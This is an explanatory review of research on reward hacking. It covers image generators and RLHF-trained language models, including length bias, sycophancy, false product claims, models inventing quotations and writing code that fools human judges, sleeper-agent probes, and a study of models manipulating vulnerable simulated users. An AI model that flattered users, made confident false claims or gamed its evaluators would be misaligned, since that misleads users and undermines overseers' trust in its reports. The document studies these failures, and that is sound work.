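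In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish "semantic collapse", where the content becomes unrecognisable, from "diversity collapse". In their tests, methods like Clark and colleagues' reached high aesthetic scores, but the images became much less varied and matched their prompts much less closely. Black and colleagues' algorithm never reached comparable scores, so differences between the final images would partly reflect how far each method had raised the score.

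It is fairer to compare training methods at the same score. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared images with aesthetic scores of about 7 and found that those from two earlier methods had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. Its own method preserved more variety, so the loss of variety depends on the training method as well as the score.

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that the common practice of applying one final score to every denoising step encourages shortcuts and repetition. That can't fully explain collapse, because Clark and colleagues saw it even though their most efficient method calculated its adjustments from the last step alone.

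Collapse isn't inevitable, at least in short training runs. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimised only the initial noise for the aesthetic score. After up to 800 training steps, the images for each prompt retained 99.2% of their original variety on a standard measure of visual difference. This is plausibly because the generator itself was unchanged, so it could still produce the same kinds of picture as before.

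### What different rewards do to an image

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared an aesthetic reward with rewards for matching the prompt. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps in each of four ways:

- on HPS, a scorer of human preference that also tracks aesthetic appeal;
- on Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects;
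- on ORM, a model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training on HPS first produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then oversaturated and unrealistic images. Aesthetic scores rose while scores for getting the requested objects right fell, and the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the two prompt-matching rewards produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. These images matched the prompts better but scored lower on aesthetics and human preference.

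Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains. The colours remained too saturated because training still favoured improvements in HPS. The images also had the structural errors seen with every other reward, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Combining judges helps if one detects errors that another misses. To test whether existing scorers detected these errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with a well-formed and a malformed image for the same prompt. A scorer was correct if it rated the well-formed image higher, and a tie counted as half a correct answer. HPS had an accuracy of 53%, close to guessing, and the LAION predictor had only 42%. Grounding DINO reached 58% and ORM 56%, but both gave identical scores to most pairs. ImageReward was the best existing scorer, at 68%.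 Adding HPS to Grounding DINO could therefore do little to reduce malformed limbs, because neither score reliably fell when a limb was malformed.

For their remedy, ArtifactReward, the researchers ask a vision-language model whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They improved the question's wording with an automatic procedure and about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored 80% on the test pairs.

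They then added it to each training reward and had GPT-4o grade the resulting images from 0 to 1. These are the grades for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
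| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The penalty improved realism in every case, but it lowered the aesthetic grade whenever the reward included HPS. The researchers attribute the lower grade to less exaggerated colour.

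The table also shows that reward hacking can distort images even as they improve overall. Every reward improved the smaller generator on both measures, even without the penalty. The larger generator started with better images, so it had more room to get worse. HPS training raised its aesthetic grade from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism grade from 0.55 to 0.47. An AI judge gave these grades and may have missed some flaws. ArtifactReward is also a proxy, and it scored the malformed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a generator trained harder on it might learn to exploit its errors.

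### Why scores outrun quality

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer two explanations for reward hacking in image generators. The first is that the highest score a good image can get depends on the prompt. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores varied considerably between prompts. Suppose that, without exploiting the scorer's flaws, a picture of a plain white cup can score at most 6 and a picture of a sunset at most 8. Training that pushes both towards 8 can improve the sunset, but it can raise the cup's score only by adding things the scorer overrates, such as dramatic light.

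Ba and colleagues blame the use of one target for all prompts. Many methods minimise C − R, where R is the weighted total of the rewards and C is a constant. But C has no effect on training, because changing a constant doesn't change which adjustments to the generator reduce the loss. The problem is more likely that nothing in this objective stops training from pushing the reward higher once a prompt's images have reached the highest reward they can earn honestly.

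Their other explanation is that some scorers predict human preferences poorly. On two sets of human choices between images, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, predicted the preferred image 60% of the time. HPS did so 73% of the time, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, reached about 88%. When the researchers trained a generator on CLIP alone, its CLIP score rose by 3.4% in the first 200 steps, while HPS and HP barely changed. By step 400 the CLIP gain had reached 7.3%, but HPS and HP, which predict human preferences better, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4% respectively.

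Their remedy sets separate target scores for each prompt. They generate 50 images per prompt and discard any image if another scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves new images towards the scores of the images that remain. GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse, and when it finds them, the system drops the responsible scorer and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

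Ten people compared the results on 300 prompts. They preferred images from this method to those from the untrained generator 76% of the time, to those from training on a weighted mix of all four scorers 80% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time. This suggests that one good scorer helped more than a mixture that included weak ones, and that training on the mixture may have been little or no better than no training.

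Better data doesn't remove the problem either. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on about 5 million human votes. When they optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against it, the score kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then declined. They also saw generators add unrequested garbled text and make images too photorealistic, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. HPSv2 had instead made Clark and colleagues' images more colourful and less realistic. The exaggeration evidently depends on the scorer, so it can't simply reflect what people like.

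Ban and colleagues added checklists for whether each image contained what the prompt asked for and, where the prompt was strict, nothing else. They also built detectors for the known exploits and used them as a veto. If a detector found garbled text, they set an above-average preference score to zero and left a below-average score unchanged. Images without garbled text got no bonus, so the generator couldn't earn reward just by avoiding it.

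In blind votes by users of Arena, a website that ranks AI models, the trained FLUX.2-dev rated 69 points higher than the original. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. A stronger generator, Ideogram-4, gained about 20 points, equivalent to winning about 53%. These results are good evidence that training on looks can produce pictures people prefer, as long as there is a check for the scorer's known mistakes.

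### When looking natural conflicts with being accurate

Some image systems restore pictures that are noisy, blurred or low in resolution. The accuracy of a restored image is judged against the original, and the image can look entirely natural while differing from it.

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that low distortion and high perceptual quality are conflicting goals. They define distortion as the average difference between restored images and their originals. Perceptual quality depends on how closely the restored images, as a group, match the statistics of real ones. If they match exactly, even an ideal observer who can't see the originals will be right only half the time when judging whether an image is restored or real.

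Their theorem shows that tightening the limit on distortion never improves the best perceptual quality any method can achieve, and usually makes it worse. This is true for every measure of distortion. The tradeoff is steepest at the extremes, where a small final gain in either accuracy or naturalness requires a large loss in the other.

An example with a single number shows why. Suppose the original signal X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a camera records Y = X + N, where N is independent noise with the same distribution. There are several ways to estimate X from Y:

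- **The most accurate estimate** is Y/2. Its mean squared error is 0.5. But these estimates have a variance of only 0.5, so they cluster closer to zero than real signals do, much as a blurred photograph has too little contrast.
- **Rescaling** the estimate to Y/√2 restores the natural variance of 1. The error of any estimate aY is 1 + 2a² − 2a, which here equals 2 − √2, or about 0.59.
- **Sampling** means picking a signal at random from those that could have produced Y, according to their probabilities. This amounts to adding fresh noise with variance 0.5 to Y/2. The results look natural, but the error rises to 1.0, because the true signal and the sampled one each vary around Y/2 with variance 0.5.

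Even picking a natural signal at random, ignoring Y, would give results that look perfect, with an error of 2. Blau and Michaeli also proved that, for squared error, perfect naturalness never requires more than twice the minimum error, which is exactly the error sampling produces.

Moving partway towards the natural distribution adds much less error than moving all the way. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula in which the added error is the square of the distance moved. In the example, closing the whole gap adds about 0.086 to the error, while closing half of it adds 0.021.

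Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy is crucial. Suppose 1,000 patients have equally ambiguous scans, each with a 10% chance of showing a lesion. The restoration with the lowest squared error would give every patient a faint mark at a tenth of a lesion's normal intensity. No real scan looks like that, but the mark accurately reflects the uncertainty. A system that always shows the most probable scan would erase all 100 lesions. A system that samples possible scans according to their probability would draw a clear lesion in about 100 scans, but on average it would erase 90 of the real lesions and add false ones to 90 healthy patients.

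Each of the sampled scans would look real and the overall number of lesions would be right, so a judge rating realism would have no reason to object. Blau and Michaeli saw a similar erasure when they restored noisy grids of handwritten digits in which some squares were blank. As the noise increased, choosing the most probable content for each square produced more and more blanks.

Unlike reward hacking, this conflict remains even if the judge of realism makes no mistakes, so developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a natural look.

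### What counts as substance in a picture

The experiments involve several kinds of substance, and a judge needs different information to check each one. A person can usually check anatomy by looking carefully at the image. Checking whether an image matches its prompt requires the prompt, and checking fidelity to a source requires the original, which may not exist in undamaged form. Judging variety requires seeing more than one picture. Lasting appeal takes time to judge, so a quick vote doesn't measure it.

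Arguably, none of this matters for a purely decorative picture, because the viewer's response is the whole goal. On this view, extra fingers or a missing object are not defects if people enjoy the image and don't mind them. The argument has some force, because the people who voted for Ban and colleagues' images were expressing the response that a decorative picture is meant to produce, and there was no hidden fact for them to get wrong.

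The collapsed images show the limits of this defence. They had high aesthetic scores, but Clark and colleagues judged their overtrained images to be subjectively worse, and Black saw all meaningful content disappear. The training therefore failed even if only people's response matters. An aesthetic score predicts how people will respond to a picture, based on pictures they have already rated, and training can make a generator produce images very different from those.

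Loss of variety is a harder case, because each picture from a collapsed generator might please someone who sees only that one. Viewers are disappointed when they see many nearly identical pictures. Their response can still be the standard, but they have to judge the whole series, and the scorers in these experiments rated one image at a time.

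## What do human ratings of summaries and answers reward?

People can see a whole picture at a glance, but they may not be able to check the claims in a text. Even so, training on people's ratings has made language models much better at writing summaries and answers. It can also make them wordier, more confident and more agreeable than the facts justify.

### Better summaries, then worse ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts that included short summaries by their writers. The researchers paid people to make about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries and used these for RLHF with the usual drift penalty. They instructed the raters closely. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

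Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings did better than both. Raters gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. It improved most in how much of the post it covered, but also in accuracy and coherence.

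The researchers then trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, with drift penalties of different strengths, to see how far they could optimise for its scores. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries less even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its scores were inversely related to people's choices. One heavily overtrained model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest". Its summaries of other posts had the same misspellings, strings of question marks and closing plea for help.

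No rater had asked for that, and the reward model had presumably never been trained on such text, so the high scores were the model's error rather than the raters'. The reward model was still a better proxy than ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts the overlap between a summary and a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues picked summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

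### Length

The summaries also got longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over imitation. Some of this is legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. But the reward model gave length more weight than people did. When somebody had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

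*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this bias toward length through each stage of training. In one of its datasets, people compared long answers to open-ended questions and preferred the longer one just 55.7% of the time. But when the reward model trained on these choices scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. Training a language model to score well on this reward model raised its average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

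To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained, though that figure is rough because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% remained. Length mattered less for technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, where more than half of the gain was unrelated to length.

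Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, almost matching the 58% for ordinary RLHF. Length alone doesn't explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won just 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty kept the model from padding or repeating itself, so it had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

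Raters can reasonably prefer a longer answer because it contains more, but they are wrong to give padding the same credit. Training can separate the two, as results on the Stack Exchange data show. The researchers removed comparisons until, at every difference in length, the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. The model trained on the remaining comparisons wrote shorter answers than it had at the start, and AI judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On the open-ended questions, the reward model was barely better than guessing after the same change, so it had probably learned little besides length before.

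### Assertiveness

A confident tone can hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of AI-written texts while another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

They then gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in these texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

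| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which contained the most. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers reported more. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, but only severe bias could produce a gap this wide.

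Readers have good reason to want direct answers from a well-informed source, but directness is not evidence of knowledge. If raters treat it as evidence, training can teach a model to make confident claims whether or not they are true.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how RLHF changed a model's claims about products. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth. In the experiment, an AI assistant helps a shopper who wants a particular feature but can see only prices. The assistant has information showing that the cheapest product has the feature, showing that it lacks it, or leaving the question open. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of the open cases and 11.8% of the cases where the product lacked it. After RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction,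 these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%.

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions, and found that it still largely tracked the facts but had stopped reporting them. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between what a model believes and what it claims. A model that consistently tells the truth scores close to 0, and so does one that consistently lies, because in both cases the claims depend on the beliefs. A score near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. The experiment used small models and a shopper who couldn't check anything, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is in commercial assistants.

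### Formatting

Evidence on formatting comes mainly from users' votes on Arena, called Chatbot Arena in 2024. That year its organisers wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so much higher, and Claude so much lower, than people's everyday experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) separated the effect of length and markdown (the codes that produce headings, bold type and lists) from the effect of content. This changed the ranking, and the organisers concluded that style had a strong effect on it.

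As an invented example of such an adjustment, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A's answers are longer and contain more lists. Suppose also that, based on votes across the whole site, an answer with this much extra length and formatting would beat an equally good one 57% of the time, which is odds of about 1.33 to 1. Dividing 1.5 by 1.33 leaves odds of about 1.13 to 1, so A would win about 53% of the time on content alone.

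A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the list of style features. LMArena cautions that this analysis is observational, and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Length has the same problem. An answer with more useful detail is usually longer, so adjusting for length can take away credit it deserved.

Of the features that sway raters, formatting is the easiest to defend as a real benefit. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph, so a voter who prefers them hasn't made a mistake. The adjusted ranking therefore measures something narrower than the original ranking does, namely which model has the better content. Neither ranking measures how often good formatting leads voters to overlook a false statement, an effect that Hosking and colleagues measured for tone.

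### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons of answers that Anthropic had collected. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

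Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. To isolate cases where agreement is a mistake, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because a correction without an explanation is a poor answer even when it is true. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher than the endorsement. For the hardest misconceptions, however, it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

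Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the false beliefs themselves, so flattery can hardly explain why they sometimes preferred the endorsements. More likely, they failed to recognise the falsehoods without internet access. The test was demanding, because the researchers had selected each endorsement as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

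The assistants favoured agreeing with users more strongly than the ratings did. When a user replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. But ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of it grew during that training.

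*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings alone are responsible.

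*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field and found that researchers had not studied whether people perceive the answers in these tests as sycophantic. This gap matters much more when a model praises a poem than when it endorses a false statement.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

The 55.7% preference for longer answers and the shift of at most 6 points for agreement are small, but training can enlarge them in two steps.

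The reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it needs rules that apply to all of them. Length is easy to detect in any answer, whereas the truth of a claim depends on the particular question. Singhal and colleagues tracked their reward models' predictions during training and found that on most comparisons they stayed close to 50/50. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length, which means that raters' mild preference for longer answers had become the reward model's main rule.

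Training then applies that rule to everything the language model writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the effect on agreement mathematically. Suppose raters prefer an answer that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it 55% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this preference scores endorsements higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. The formula for image generators applies here too: with a drift penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by e^(0.2/β). If the starting model endorsed it 20% of the time, the same 55% preference among raters produces a trained model that endorses it 65% of the time when β is 0.1, and 93% when β is 0.05.

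This example assumes that all endorsements get one score and all corrections get another. When scores vary within each group, endorsement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(score/β) is higher among the starting model's endorsements than among its corrections. Under weak training, this amounts to comparing the two average scores. Under strong training, a few endorsements with extremely high scores can make endorsement more common even if endorsements score lower on average.

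Raters can also favour agreement in most comparisons without weak training making the model agree more. Suppose raters prefer endorsements to corrections 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is blatant. They then prefer endorsements in 54% of comparisons overall. But the reward model's scores reflect the logarithm of the odds, so the tenth pairing (−4.6) outweighs the other nine combined (+0.4 each), and corrections get the higher average score.

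Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts, which could help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

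Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person is more likely to share the misconception. They have not tested this. If they are right, votes from an assistant's own users would be a riskier training signal than judgements from independent raters.

### Which biases persist in current reward models

Developers have known about these biases for years, and their attempts to correct them have had mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and among the strongest available. To test for length bias, they compared how the models scored a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a wordy correct answer to mathematics problems. The oldest model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training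 data to prevent this, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list of options.

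The researchers reduced these faults without retraining the models. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction in which the model represents hedging. Removing each answer's component along that direction before scoring made the score depend much less on hedging. The same method worked for length and, in three of the five models, for position. Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy on a standard test of reward models only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

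This treatment worked less well on agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right, or had other drawbacks. This is expected if agreement is partly a legitimate signal, because whether an answer should agree depends on whether the user is correct, while hedging is visible in the answer's wording.

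The other stubborn bias concerned writing style. Every reward model gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues warn that if a reward model gives higher scores to the style of the language model it was built from, using it to train that language model may reward familiar phrasing instead of better answers.

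## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead people?

Some failures of training on ratings are easy to catch. Anyone who reads an overtrained summary full of misspellings will reject it, however high its reward model score. It would be worse if this training produced wrong answers that people accept, because the system would then seem to improve. The best-known experiment on this question is by Wen and colleagues, but critics have since found serious faults in it. Other evidence comes from users' feedback on AI products, though these users differ from paid raters in important ways.

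### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues predicted that training a language model on an automatic score would also lead hurried human judges to approve more of its outputs, without making those outputs more correct. Misleading these judges is harder than fooling a reward model, because the language model never receives their ratings during training.

Their reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut each question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. They trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

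The programming task used the model Deepseek-Coder-7B and problems from the APPS collection. The model was rewarded for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between the judges themselves. The code's actual correctness had a lower correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts. They assessed outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF.

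| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate, or the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

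The judges tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most judges (71% and 76% in the two reading settings and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people weren't responsible for the increase. With only ten programming judges, though, the statistical evidence for the increase in that group was borderline (p = 0.049). The researchers also trained models on true correctness as a check. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often.

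### How the wrong outputs won approval

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of statistics, and a judge commented that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also argued more consistently. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed that its argument was unreliable.

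In the programming task, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed a judge's first test, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, yet the judge caught only the starting model's error. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which judges found hard to follow, so they relied more on their own tests.

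Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A simpler explanation fits equally well. Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the judges also wrote simple tests, so a program tuned to pass the first will often pass the second, even if the model has no representation of a judge.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier work had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% at separating good programs from bad ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On the RLHF model, an improved version of the probe did little better than guessing.

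This result is easy to overinterpret. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats a near-chance probe result as a failure to transfer between tasks, not as evidence that the model has no internal signal. The probe may also have had little to detect, because a model can write a wrong program without representing that it is wrong, whereas the sleeper agent had learned to produce flaws on cue.

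### The faults that critics found

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The original starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time before any RLHF.

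Chandna and colleagues then found two faults in the code. First, the code cut the model's copy of each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. GPT-4o seems to have been a competent checker, because it chose the right answer from the full passage at least 92% of the time.

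Second, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, but no part of the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and almost the only thing it could improve was how well it argued. If it could answer about 13% of the questions and had to guess on the rest, it would have been right only about 57% of the time even with perfect reading. In the original experiment, its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards.

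To remove these faults, the critics switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs. They gave the full passage to the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, and the hacking disappeared.

In a further test, Chandna and colleagues put both faults back but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text mattered a lot. But accuracy didn't fall as training continued, so there was no reward hacking by their definition, which requires reward to rise while correctness falls. In their summary, they attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing information, but this test suggests that the older model or the lack of reasoning also contributed.

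Their definition is also narrower than the original claim that approval rises while correctness stays flat. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance might still be getting better at persuading people. Only a new study with human judges could settle whether this happens.

The critics retrained models in only one of the three settings, partly because each run used eight high-end processors for about three days. For programming, they made only partial checks. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read, but the critics did not retrain a model without it.

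According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said they limited the information on purpose, since people who check AI outputs don't have full information either. They also said that the human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story. The critics replied that the paper never mentions these restrictions and that the earlier judges had other help in checking an argument.

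The defence is reasonable for the reward model, because most people take about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so a judge with three minutes can't check everything. It is much weaker for the model being trained, because developers can simulate a hurried judge and still give that model the passage.

### What survives the critique

People who had the full passage accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. That result still stands, and the critique doesn't dispute it. But the critique does undermine the claim that misleading behaviour "naturally emerges" from standard training practices, at least in the reading task. The evidence there supports the narrower conclusion that training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing when the model can't find the truth and its judge can't check.

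Those conditions occur in practice, because people often ask assistants about things that neither side can look up. But a model can also learn to mislead when it has the correct information, as long as the judge can't check. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained made far more false claims even when it had information that the product lacked the feature.

The programming result is more credible. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the judge's main weakness, its reliance on a few simple tests, was deliberate and openly described. But the result comes from ten judges and one small model, and nobody has repeated it.

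Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, but with feedback from users rather than paid raters.

### Models that single out vulnerable users

Feedback from users is attractive to developers because it is free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), tested what a model might learn from it. (Micah Carroll later co-wrote the critique.) The researchers used other language models to play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the feedback its latest answers received. They created four settings:

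- **Therapy:** a user describes an urge to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- **Booking:** the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it in the short term if they do.
- **Politics:** a user's question reveals an opinion, and the user approves of agreement.

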